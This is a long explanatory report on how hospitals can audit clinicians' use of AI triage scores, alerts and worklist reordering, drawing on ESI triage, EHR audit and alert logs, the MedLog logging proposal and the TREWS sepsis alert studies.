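# Auditing how clinicians use AI triage outputs in real hospital workflows

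## AI triage in hospitals and what it means to rely on it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals do it when patients arrive at the emergency department, when someone's condition worsens on a ward, and in radiology, where there are more scans waiting than staff can read at once. Many hospitals now use software that estimates risk from a patient's data and gives staff an AI triage output, meaning a score, alert, urgency level, queue position or written recommendation that may affect whom they see or treat first.

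A clinician usually still makes the final decision when a hospital uses AI triage. Auditors try to determine afterwards whether the clinician saw the tool's output, considered it and did anything differently because of it. This is difficult because hospital records tend to include the output and the decision but very little of what happened between them.

### The main forms of output

At the emergency desk, the output is a suggested urgency level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Several of the paper's authors work for the tool's maker or its parent group. The nurse enters the patient's complaint and vital signs as usual. The model uses these, along with age, sex, mode of arrival and known medical problems, to estimate the chances of intensive care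 or death in hospital, of emergency surgery, and of admission. If either of the first two chances passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines a level from 3 to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and the nurse may enter a different level.

On the wards, the output is usually an alert. The software recalculates a patient's risk score as new vital signs and blood results come in. For example, if a man's score passes a set threshold two days after bowel surgery, his nurse's phone shows a warning of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deterioration alerts work the same way but warn of general decline instead of one disease.

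Radiology tools often reorder the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case, without displaying a message. The software analyses each scan on arrival and might move a head scan with a suspected bleed from fourteenth place to first. Language models, a more recent addition, produce written comments. For example, when a doctor drafts a note sending a patient with chest pain back to the waiting room, the model might add a comment that the note mentions no heart tracing. Such comments are hard to audit because a doctor can act on only part of one.

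### The Emergency Severity Index

The urgency levels in the first example follow the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions. The first two assign level 1 to patients who need a lifesaving intervention now and level 2 to those with a high-risk presentation. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many resources, such as blood tests or imaging, the visit will take. Level 3 means several, level 4 one and level 5 none, according to a summary for students at TTUHSC, a Texas health sciences university. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs to catch patients heading for a less urgent level who are sicker than they look.

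The ESI complicates an audit because, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, it sets no maximum wait for a doctor. A level alone does not determine when a patient is seen. The Emergency Nurses Association also reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose levels based on free beds instead of the patient's condition, and it cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct level only 59% of the time. The level a nurse enters is therefore a poor standard for judging the tool.

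The tool's level is also an imperfect standard for judging the nurse's. In the system that Levin and colleagues describe, levels 3 to 5 depend on the probability of admission, whereas nurses using the ESI assign those levels by counting the resources they expect the patient to need. A patient who needs a blood test, a scan and a drip but will almost certainly go home could therefore get different levels from the nurse and the model without either being wrong.

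### The chain from output to outcome

Most research on AI triage measures only how well the tools predict. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an area under the curve of 0.874. This means the model gives a randomly chosen patient who went on to need critical care or to deteriorate a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 87% of the time. The review adds that such a figure does not establish better outcomes for patients. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues) reviewed 40 studies and described both the tools' integration into nurses' work and their effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined.

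Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose tracing what happens after the prediction. Their pathway has five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, how the output is handled by people and workflow, the resulting decision, and harm. A risk can grow or be caught at any stage. An audit of clinicians' use needs to divide the middle of this pathway more finely and reconstruct eight links: the model produces an output, the hospital's systems receive it, a display shows it, the clinician notices it, weighs it, makes a decision, someone acts on the decision, and the patient fares well or badly.

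A hypothetical case shows how each link can fail. A 74-year-old woman with early sepsis comes to the emergency desk tired and slightly confused, with a mild fever and a fast pulse. The nurse is leaning towards level 3, but the correct level is 2, which is also what the model would give if it had complete data.

| Link | How the chain breaks |
|---|---|
| Output produced | The nurse has not entered a temperature, and the model does not run without one. |
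| Delivered | The model runs, but its connection to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' notes and orders, is down. |
| Displayed | The result reaches the EHR, but this workstation has an older triage screen with no panel for it. |
| Noticed | The panel shows level 2 while the nurse is looking at the patient. |
| Weighed | The nurse sees the 2 and dismisses it without a thought, after a shift full of poor suggestions. |
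| Decision made | The nurse thinks the 2 is probably right but enters 3, because no bed is free. |
| Action taken | The nurse enters 2, and the patient still waits ninety minutes in a full department. |
| Patient outcome | A doctor sees her within ten minutes and starts antibiotics, and she deteriorates anyway. |

An auditor who has only the model's output and the nurse's entry can't tell whether a break occurred at delivery, display, noticing, weighing or decision. Each could leave the same record, a 2 from the model and a 3 from the nurse. Counting all five as "overrides" would be wrong for at least three of them, since a nurse who never took in a suggestion cannot have overridden it. The breaks also need different remedies, such as repairing a connection, improving the model, or making a bed available when the nurse had none to offer. Hospitals keep several kinds of log that can distinguish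 some of these cases.

Outcomes do not settle the matter either. If the woman had had a passing virus, she would have recovered at level 3 and nobody would have reviewed her triage. Evidence from outside hospitals shows that measuring only a tool's outputs, their uptake or patient outcomes can lead to different views of its safety. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days.

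### Agreement and reliance

Exposure means the output was on a screen in front of the clinician, whether or not the clinician noticed it. In the table above, exposure begins only once the display works. Agreement means the clinician's final decision matches the output, for whatever reason. Reliance means the output changed the decision or replaced a check that the clinician would otherwise have made.

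A nurse can agree with the tool without relying on it. Suppose a man of 66 arrives with back pain and the tool suggests level 4. Nurse Lind examines him, repeats his blood pressure and settles on level 4 before she looks at the panel, so she has not relied on the tool when she enters 4. Now suppose Nurse Okafor sees the same patient on another day. Okafor would normally repeat the blood pressure reading, because back pain at this age occasionally comes from a leaking aorta, but he sees the 4, skips the second reading and enters 4. He has relied on the tool without clicking anything to accept its suggestion, and perhaps without being aware of it. Both nurses record the same urgency level. The only trace of the difference is the missing second blood pressure reading, which could be missing for many other reasons.

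If the aorta is leaking, the tool and both nurses were wrong. Okafor's mistake is overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Lind reached the same wrong conclusion on her own, so retraining her to question the software would not address her mistake. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as did the nurse who saw a correct level 2 for the woman with sepsis and dismissed it. The nurse whose workstation had no panel did not underrely, because there was no AI output to reject.

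Automation bias is a tendency, over many cases, to accept a machine's advice with less checking than it needs. A single skipped blood pressure reading does not establish this bias, because nurses also skip readings when they are busy, and some advice is reliable enough to replace a check, which is much of the reason to buy the tool.

Clinicians normally rely on some triage tools without clicking anything. A radiologist who takes the top case from a reordered worklist has let the software choose which patient comes first, and may not know it. A ward nurse may also put off calling the doctor about a feverish patient because no sepsis alert has fired, and an auditor would then have no alert record to examine.

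Reliance is hard to measure because it depends on what the clinician would have done without the output. A study can sometimes estimate this, for instance by having nurses write down a level before the tool displays its own, but routine care seldom allows such a clear comparison. After the departments that Levin and colleagues studied introduced their tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Given the size of these changes, the tool probably influenced nurses. But the number of visits also grew by 9.6%, the mix of patients may have shifted, and one cannot tell from the totals in which visits a nurse changed her mind, or whether she was right to.

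Overreliance and underreliance are also hard to measure because both require a judgement about when the AI was right. A level 4 rating can be reasonable given everything known at triage and look badly wrong six hours later. An auditor who judges by the eventual diagnosis will find more overreliance than one who judges by the information available at the time, so the audit needs to choose its standard before anyone opens the records.

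### Why the clinician's check matters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For AI triage, that argument commonly depends on a nurse or doctor catching enough of the model's mistakes. Hospital managers seem to take a similar view. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a November 2025 survey in which health system leaders preferred AI with human oversight and considered unsupervised AI risky. However, a vendor released the survey, and it recorded opinions about oversight, not how well oversight works.

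The argument has a simple arithmetic form. The chance that a seriously ill patient gets too low a level is the chance that the tool rates the patient too low, multiplied by the chance that the clinician fails to correct it:

P(patient missed) = P(tool misses) × P(clinician misses, given that the tool has missed)

A triage tool might rate 100 of 1,000 seriously ill patients too low, in a hospital where nurses working alone would recognise 80% of such patients. If the nurses judge just as well after seeing the tool's low rating, they will miss 20 of the 100. If the rating reassures them and they catch only half, they will miss 50. These numbers are invented, but in a real hospital, too, the share of underrated patients that nurses miss cannot be calculated from the tool's accuracy and the nurses' unaided accuracy.

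Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them. The task was diagnosis, so the figure does not carry over to triage, but the study shows that clinicians given bad advice can do worse than those given none. The same article draws on recent work on oversight to argue that a clinician must be present and have the knowledge to judge the output, enough attention to do so, the authority to depart from it and a real opportunity to step in. A triage nurse with a queue of patients may be too busy to check the output properly, even with the authority to depart from it.

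### How many hospitals use and evaluate these tools

The fullest figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey. Of these hospitals, 69% used predictive AI, meaning models that estimate risks or classify patients. On a separate question about uses, 70% reported predicting inpatients' health trajectories or risks, and 55% reported help with interpreting medical images.

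These categories cover more than triage. The first includes falls as well as sepsis, and the second includes software that marks up an image without changing the worklist. The questionnaire, AHA (2025), has no separate item for urgency levels at the emergency desk, so the survey cannot show how many hospitals use a tool like the one in the first example.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government data brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The figure for 2025 is lower, but the two were measured differently, so they don't show that use declined. The brief counts only models integrated with the EHR and excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure includes models outside the EHR and keeps the "don't know" answers in the total. In 2024, 86% of hospitals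 in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

In data from 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use. The share was 58% for all or most models, and 18% of hospitals did not know. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but a somewhat larger group of model users, and found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may know more about a model's statistics than about what happens at the triage desk.

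The wording of the survey question matters more than the difference between 58% and 53%. In its 2025 questionnaire, AHA asks what share of models has undergone "evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". Impact could include what clinicians do with the outputs, but AHA does not ask about that separately. A hospital that recalculates its sepsis model's accuracy every quarter can truthfully tick "all models" without ever checking whether nurses read the alerts.

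## What electronic logs record about AI outputs

A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses read sepsis alerts will usually check its electronic logs first, which cover every shift and take up no clinician's time. Logs are good evidence of what machines did, such as a server sending an alert at 14:00. They are weaker evidence of what people did, because software records a person's activity only when they click, type or log in, and a nurse can read an alert and think about it without doing any of these.

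### Audit, alert and model logs

The EHR automatically keeps an audit log, a time-stamped list of who opened or changed what, originally so that hospitals could control access to patients' records. Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, explain that virtually all US EHRs now track at least four facts about each access: the user, the patient record, the time and the action, such as viewing a list of the patient's problems. Some logs also identify the computer. The detail varies by vendor, and a log may show that a doctor opened a record but not which note or result she viewed.

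The alert log records each alert that fires, who received it and any response, such as a confirmation, a dismissal or a reason for overriding it. It comes from the software that sends the alerts, which may be part of the EHR or a separate product. The model log records the AI model's version, inputs and output for each run. Whoever operates the model keeps this log, whether that is the EHR vendor, another company or the hospital's data team. A tool that reorders a radiology worklist without sending an alert may leave nothing in the alert log.

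None of these logs covers the whole path from output to action, so an auditor has to join them by patient, user and time. The auditor usually starts with a run in the model log, looks for an alert about the same patient in the next few seconds, notes who received it, and then searches the audit log for what that person and others did in the patient's record. Each step can go wrong. The model log often contains no clinician's name, because a timer started the run. One system may identify the patient by a hospital number and another by a visit number. If two systems' clocks differ by a minute, a nurse can appear to have answered an alert before it fired.

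### One alert in the logs

The following extract is invented. It concerns a man two days after bowel surgery whose sepsis score has passed the threshold for an alert.

| Time | Log | Person or process | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:07 | Model | Scheduled job | Sepsis model 3.2 run for patient 5521; latest lactate from 06:10; score 71; alert threshold 60 |
| 14:00:09 | Alert | Nurse Marsh | Sepsis alert sent to ward phone 8 |
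| 14:00:12 | Alert | Ward phone 8 | Alert delivered |
| 14:06:41 | Audit | Nurse Marsh | Opened summary page of patient 5521 at workstation 12 |
| 14:06:58 | Alert | Nurse Marsh | Alert dismissed; reason "already being treated" |
| 14:21:30 | Audit | Dr Novak | Viewed laboratory results of patient 5521 at workstation 4 |
| 14:23:05 | Audit | Dr Novak | Ordered blood cultures and lactate for patient 5521 |

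The entry at 14:00:07 proves that version 3.2 of the model ran and produced a score of 71 from particular data. It also shows that the latest lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis, was almost eight hours old. It does not prove that the score was right or that the server sent it anywhere.

The alert had been delivered to a phone by 14:00:12, but the clinician may not have been exposed to it, because the phone could have been on a charger or in a colleague's pocket.

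At 14:06:41 someone using Marsh's login opened the patient's summary page. This counts as exposure if the score was visible without scrolling, but she may still have missed it. Nurses open summary pages for many reasons, and she might have opened this one to enter a temperature.

The dismissal 17 seconds later is the best evidence in the extract that Marsh noticed the alert, since she had to act on the alert itself. It does not prove that she considered it, because people can clear a message by habit and choose whichever reason is quickest to select. An auditor can still check the reason she gave against the medication record. If the record shows no antibiotic before 14:06, the man was probably not "already being treated" for sepsis.

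Dr Novak's order came 23 minutes after the alert, but he never received the alert, and no entry connects him to it. Marsh may have phoned him because of it, even though she had dismissed it, or he may have noticed on his afternoon round that the man was shivering. The order would look the same in either case, so the extract does not show whether anyone relied on the model. A simple analysis would still count this as a success, because the right tests followed the alert within the hour.

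### How well log entries match what people did

The discussion so far has assumed that the log entries are accurate. Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed 85 studies that used audit logs to study clinical work and found that only 19 had validated their results in some way, nine of them by direct observation. The errors could be large for short activities. In one study, the logs overestimated EHR use per visit by 43% (4.3 minutes, against 3.0 timed by observers). In another, they underestimated it by 33% (1.6 minutes against 2.4). Estimates of the length of whole appointments ranged from 14% too short to 29% too long. Little of this research concerns triage staff. Only five of the 85 studies took place in emergency departments, and two looked specifically at nurses.

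Validation has not kept up with the growth in log research. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed another 102 studies, of which eight reported any validation. Those eight checked measures such as trainee doctors' working hours and time spent logged in. None tested whether someone had read a particular alert or score. The review excluded studies of decision-support logs, so such tests may exist elsewhere.

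Many of the errors come from deciding what a gap in the log means. Suppose a nurse opens a patient's summary and doesn't click again for 20 seconds. She may have studied the risk score, or turned away to answer a relative. EHR vendors set a time-out for such gaps. According to Rule and colleagues' 2022 review, Epic treats a gap of five seconds between clicks or keystrokes as the end of active use. Cerner counts actions less than 45 seconds apart as active use, and also any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. The nurse's 20 seconds would therefore count as inactivity under Epic's rule and as use under Cerner's, whatever she was doing. Even specialists can get these rules wrong. The review originally omitted Cerner's 45-second limit, which a *Correction to* the article (2022) added. Researchers who set their own time-outs have chosen ones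 from 30 seconds to five minutes.

Short time-outs miss people who read without touching the mouse, while long ones count a page as in use after the clinician has walked away. On shared workstations, the log can also attribute actions to the wrong person. If a nurse leaves her session open and a colleague dismisses an alert, the log attributes the dismissal to the nurse, even if she never saw the alert. Where the log identifies the workstation, an auditor can search for one login in use at two places at once, or compare the entries with the staff rota, but neither check will catch a colleague who uses the session for ten seconds while the nurse is at the next bed.

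Some of the mismatch comes from the vendor's definitions. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes a test at a mental health hospital in Toronto. Over three days, a research assistant worked through ten scripted runs in a copy of the EHR that contained only mock patients, recording the screen and noting the time of each task in a spreadsheet. The team compared eight measures with the vendor's figures and found differences of 9% to 60%. Total time in the EHR and time spent on orders differed by less than 20%. Documentation and chart review times differed by 57% to 60% on one of the days. The article's discussion also mentions a 124% discrepancy for time spent on allergies, which is outside the range reported as the main result.

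With the vendor's help, the team traced several of these differences to the software's definitions. The software counted a patient as "seen" only if the user completed a certain action, such as filling in a form. It counted all work between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. as after-hours, whatever shift the doctor was on. Its timers could also assign a task to the wrong part of the chart when the task was part of a larger page.

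Other hospitals cannot use an error rate that comes from one tester in one hospital. The same article cites earlier work with screen recordings in which each minute in the audit log matched 0.95 minutes of observed use, so logs can measure total time well. The large percentage errors tend to occur in tasks that take less than half a minute per patient, and a glance at a suggested urgency level takes far less than that. An auditor should therefore be wary of any claim that nurses spent an average of four seconds on the AI panel.

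### What happened after 799 alerts

Logs may be more useful for the order of events than for how long each one lasted. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) followed 799 alerts sent to 75 primary-care physicians in Massachusetts in 2010 and 2011. The alerts warned about the medicines of older patients who had just gone home from hospital, and some recommended a change of medication or a test. This evidence comes from outside hospitals, and the alerts did not use AI. But like many triage scores, they did not interrupt anyone, and each waited in the physician's inbox until someone opened it.

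The physician the alert was addressed to opened 627 of them (78.5%). Staff or other clinicians were the first to open the rest, so an auditor who assumed that the intended reader had seen every opened alert would have been wrong for about one in five. The researchers could trace the next steps for 616 of the 627. In 208 cases (34%), the physician viewed the patient's record within five minutes. In the other 408, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, after which the physician turned to another patient or did nothing further in the EHR. In 15 seconds, a physician could have read a short message and reasonably concluded that it needed no action, or left it open while looking for the next one.

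The share of alerts that "led to action" depended heavily on the researchers' definition, and an auditor could truthfully report either 67% or 19% for the same alerts and physicians. When the researchers extended the period to the end of the following day and included alerts that others had opened, physicians had done something in the patient's record after 538 of the 799 alerts (67%). Only 154 alerts (19%) were followed by an action specific to medication, even though all the alerts were about medication and viewing the medication list counted as such an action.

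Neither figure measures the effect of the alerts, because the log analysis covered only patients for whom an alert had gone out, and physicians often open the records of recently discharged patients anyway. In the original trial, which had a comparison group, the alerts neither increased outpatient visits nor reduced readmissions.

Amroze and colleagues also had to work out what the logs meant, because many variables lacked clear documentation. They created simulated patients and triggered alerts for them. A physician opened the alerts and moved through the records while a data manager matched each action to the codes that appeared in the log. The Toronto test used a similar method, and a hospital can do the same before an audit to learn which log entries, if any, its own AI panel produces.

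A second difficulty was that the EHR did not record how the inbox had looked at earlier dates. To find out how many messages had been waiting when an alert arrived, the researchers had to collect a year of messages and remove those the physician had already completed. AI scores present the same problem. An auditor who opens a patient's summary page today may see a newer score, perhaps in a newer layout, and learn little about what was on the screen at the time under audit.

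### Scores displayed and scores looked at

It is easy to mistake a count of displays for a measure of use, as a COVID-19 risk score in New York illustrates. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that NYU Langone Health introduced in May 2020 to identify inpatients at low risk of getting worse, who might be ready to leave hospital or move to a lower level of care. The software calculated a new score every 30 minutes. Clinicians could see it in a coloured column on their patient lists or in a COVID-19 summary report for a single patient.

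To assess adoption, the team counted how often the EHR displayed the score. In three weeks it appeared in 1,122 patient lists and 3,374 summary reports. Opening a list of 20 patients adds one to the first count, whether the doctor compares all 20 scores or only looks up a phone number. To work out how many patients' scores were displayed, an auditor would need to know which patients were on each list and which rows fitted on the screen. Even with those details, the auditor could not tell whether the doctor looked at the score column.

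The count of summary reports is a better measure of attention, because the clinician had chosen a particular patient. But the report also contained vital signs, blood results and medicines, and a clinician could have opened it for any of those. Over the three weeks, the number of lists per day rose while the number of reports fell. Razavian and colleagues suggest that lists rose because outreach had persuaded more staff to add the column, and that reports fell because fewer patients with COVID-19 were in hospital. They describe the figures as preliminary evidence that clinicians were starting to use the scores in their work. The figures support the narrower claim that more clinicians had the column on their screens. Razavian and colleagues left the effect on clinicians' decisions to later research.

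Hovering over a score was a better sign of attention, since it opened a box with the recent trend and the factors behind the score. A log of hovers would have shown which patients' scores clinicians wanted to examine, but the article doesn't report how many there were.

The choice of denominator, the number of occasions on which an event could have happened, matters here too. In the first ten days the model made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients. Most of them probably never reached anyone's screen, because a new one replaced each after half an hour. Dividing discharges by predictions would make it seem that clinicians ignored the model almost completely. An auditor joining the logs would also need to know that the screen reversed the model's scale. The model calculated the probability of a good outcome, while the screen showed risk from 0 to 100, so a raw output of 0.90 appeared as 10.

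### MedLog

In *A global log for medical AI*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Noori, Boussina and colleagues propose MedLog, a common format for model logs. They took the idea from syslog, a protocol that computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. They argue that a new log is needed because EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. An audit log gains an entry when a user does something in a record, so it gains none when a scheduled job calculates a sepsis score. When a nurse later opens the page that displays the score, the entry identifies the page but not the version of the model, the data it used or the score it produced.

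A MedLog record covers one run of one model and has nine fields. The right-hand column below fills them in for the invented sepsis alert.

| Field | Contents | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, times, server and version of the protocol | Event 90417, 14:00:07 |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with links to its documentation | Sepsis model 3.2 |
| User identity | The person or process that called the model | Scheduled job |
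| Target identity | The patient or other subject of the output | Patient 5521 |
| Inputs | The data given to the model, or a pointer to them | Vital signs from 13:52, lactate from 06:10 |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Material from inside the run, such as confidence estimates or a language model's reasoning | How much each input added to the score |
| Outputs | Results intended for patients or clinicians | Score 71, "possible sepsis" |
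| Outcomes | Later clinical actions or results for the patient | Blood cultures ordered at 14:23 |
| User feedback | Ratings, comments or responses | "Already being treated" |

The software builds the record from a series of messages. The first, sent when the model starts, creates the event identifier and records the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same identifier and add the remaining fields as they become available, which may be days later for an outcome. A run that fails halfway still leaves a record, so an auditor can distinguish a crash from a low score. If the alerting software also stores the identifier, the auditor doesn't have to use timestamps to match alerts to runs. But a run that never starts leaves no record. If a triage model doesn't run until the nurse has entered a temperature, the auditor can find the patients it skipped only by checking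 a list of everyone who arrived.

Someone also has to decide whether the blood cultures resulted from the alert and so belong in the outcomes field, because the identifier does not show this. Noori and colleagues allow several grounds for this decision, including a clinician's own statement, closeness in time and statistical methods that imitate a trial, and they suggest recording how strong each link is. They warn that closeness in time does not establish cause. In their pilot in a Bern intensive care unit, blood tests became more frequent after alarms, but the patients' decline could have prompted both the alarms and the tests.

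MedLog's main weakness for auditing clinicians' use is how it defines two fields. "User identity" means whoever called the model, which for most alerts is software. "Outputs" means what the system intended people to see. A hospital could fill in both fields correctly for every run and still have no evidence that a nurse had the score in front of her. Noori and colleagues allow for that evidence in the outcomes field, which may include traces from the EHR audit log of what clinicians did after viewing an output. MedLog therefore still depends on the audit log, with its time-outs and shared logins, to link what was on the screen to a particular person. Noori and colleagues also acknowledge that naming an individual clinician is harder in inpatient teams than in outpatient care.

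Storage is the other practical problem. In Bern, the model ran every five minutes and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in under four months, more than 1,000 per patient. Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital could generate gigabytes to terabytes a day. They suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, then switching to random samples or to fuller records only when something looks risky. Short summaries could be kept longer than detailed traces. Records can also point to data in the EHR instead of copying it, as the Bern records did, but a pointer helps an auditor only if the data have not changed since.

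Auditors can study only the AI runs that a hospital's logs record. Noori and colleagues point out that a log triggered by risk will favour cases already recognised as unusual, and may miss slow failures or automation bias that builds up over years of routine use. Their pilot in Ho Chi Minh City created a record only when the model's estimate passed the alert threshold. An auditor can use such a log to study false alarms, but it has no entries for patients whom the model wrongly scored below the threshold. In triage, a reassuringly low score may do the most harm, so a random sample of uneventful runs is worth storing.

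### Other ways of recording AI outputs

Noori and colleagues state that no broadly adopted standard records each instance of AI use in clinical care. They intend MedLog to build on existing standards that cover parts of the task. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard for exchanging health data, defines formats for patients, practitioners, observations and audit events, to which a MedLog record can refer. Under PROV, a general web standard for tracing where data came from, the MedLog record is classed as a thing, the model run as an activity, and the model and its user as agents. OpenTelemetry is a set of tools for collecting event data and moving it between systems. A hospital using all three would still have to decide which facts about each AI output to keep, and MedLog's nine fields are meant to specify those facts.

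MedLog's authors tested it in four pilots and say that it still needs agreement across the field before different hospitals' logs can work together. One of the pilots shows how a vendor's product may store its own outputs. At Mount Sinai in New York, Epic's model for predicting missed appointments writes each prediction into the patient's appointment record, and the EHR then displays it on several different screens. An auditor could read the saved prediction but would have to look elsewhere to find out who had opened which screen. The same would be true of a triage score stored this way.

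Hospitals that build their own systems can log more of what users do. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford staff question a language model about a patient's record and also runs fixed tasks, such as screening patients for possible transfer. For the fixed tasks, the system logs response times, errors and the amount of text processed. Clinicians can record whether they agree with a recommendation. Depending on the task, the team also tracks how often people open, view and copy the output, and what proportion of flagged patients receive the recommended follow-up.

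These measures record opening and copying, which MedLog has no separate fields for. Copying is more informative than opening, because a doctor who pastes a summary into a note has at least selected the text, while an opened page may go unread. Copying is a better measure for written outputs than for scores, since a nurse who accepts a suggested level 3 has no text to copy. Shah and colleagues' follow-up rates are easier to apply to triage, but they have the same limit as the physicians' actions after the 799 alerts, because some patients would have received the follow-up without the AI.

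## Log studies of alerts and imaging worklists

In 2018 and 2019, five Johns Hopkins hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from EHR data. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams et al., 2021) used the system's logs up to March 2020 to study how often clinicians responded to the alerts and whether patients then received antibiotics sooner. Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, which one of the two founded.

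A TREWS alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list and does not interrupt anyone. Clicking it opens a page with the reasons for the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The page also includes an optional question for doctors, and for other clinicians with similar duties such as nurse practitioners, about whether the patient currently has sepsis.

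### Dismissals that count as adoption

The following counts from the log are of patient encounters, meaning emergency department visits or hospital stays. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Stage | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by TREWS | 469,419 | |
| Flagged with an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of those screened |
| Evaluation entered within one hour | 16,768 | 53% of those flagged |
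| Evaluation entered within three hours | 22,982 | 73% of those flagged |
| Evaluation entered at any time | 28,243 | 89% of those flagged |
| Sepsis confirmed | 10,644 | 38% of those evaluated |
| Alert dismissed | 17,599 | 62% of those evaluated |

Henry and colleagues describe the 89% as high adoption. They counted an evaluation whichever answer the clinician gave, so a doctor who dismissed every alert within two seconds would have an adoption rate of 100%. If they had counted only confirmed alerts, the rate would have been 34%. They had a reason for this definition, since TREWS is meant to prompt an assessment for sepsis, which can correctly end in dismissing the alert. But a recorded answer does not prove that the clinician assessed the patient. The 89% also has no time limit, so the 73% is more useful in a disease where hours matter.

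A missing entry is also hard to interpret, because a doctor could see the icon, examine the patient and order antibiotics without opening the page.

The counts also allow a rough test of whether clinicians were clicking by habit. Among patients who met the researchers' definition of sepsis in a later analysis of the records, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated (5,388 of 7,603). Among all other patients, the counts imply that they confirmed 25% (5,256 of 20,640). Clicking by habit would have produced similar rates in both groups, so many clinicians were probably using what they knew about the patient. However, some of the gap may come from the definition itself, which relied partly on orders that suggest a suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is more likely to place such orders.

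About half of the confirmed alerts therefore concerned patients who did not meet the definition of sepsis. Some of these may be cases of overreliance, in which a doctor accepted a false alarm and gave unnecessary antibiotics. In others, early treatment may have prevented the organ damage that the definition required. Henry and colleagues did not measure over-prescription and left the question to later research.

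The 89% looks very high next to the figures for other tools. Henry and colleagues cite earlier systems in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with Epic's sepsis model and reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts in 2023. These rates are comparable only if they share a denominator. The TREWS figure is the share of flagged encounters with at least one evaluation. If a doctor answers one of ten alerts about a patient, the response rate is 100% by patient and 10% by alert.

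### True cases that clinicians dismissed

Henry and colleagues also looked for factors associated with a response. They analyzed 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated the alerts for 3,035 of these patients (80%) within three hours.

To study dismissals, the researchers narrowed the group to 2,463 patients whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours and who went on to receive antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for a hospice or another hospital. The antibiotic requirement made it more likely that the patients had sepsis. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of the alerts (29%). The table gives risk ratios adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 1.28 means the event was 28% more likely when the factor was present.

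| Factor | Evaluation within three hours | Dismissal of a true case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician works in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Patient lacks typical signs of sepsis | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Patient has severe acute illness | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Patient is over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 | 1.20 |
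| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 | 1.19 |

Patients lacked typical signs if at most one of their temperature, white blood cell count and lactate was abnormal. Clinicians were as likely to answer alerts about these patients as about others, but more likely to answer "no". This is a problem for an early warning system, which is mainly meant to find patients before the signs are obvious.

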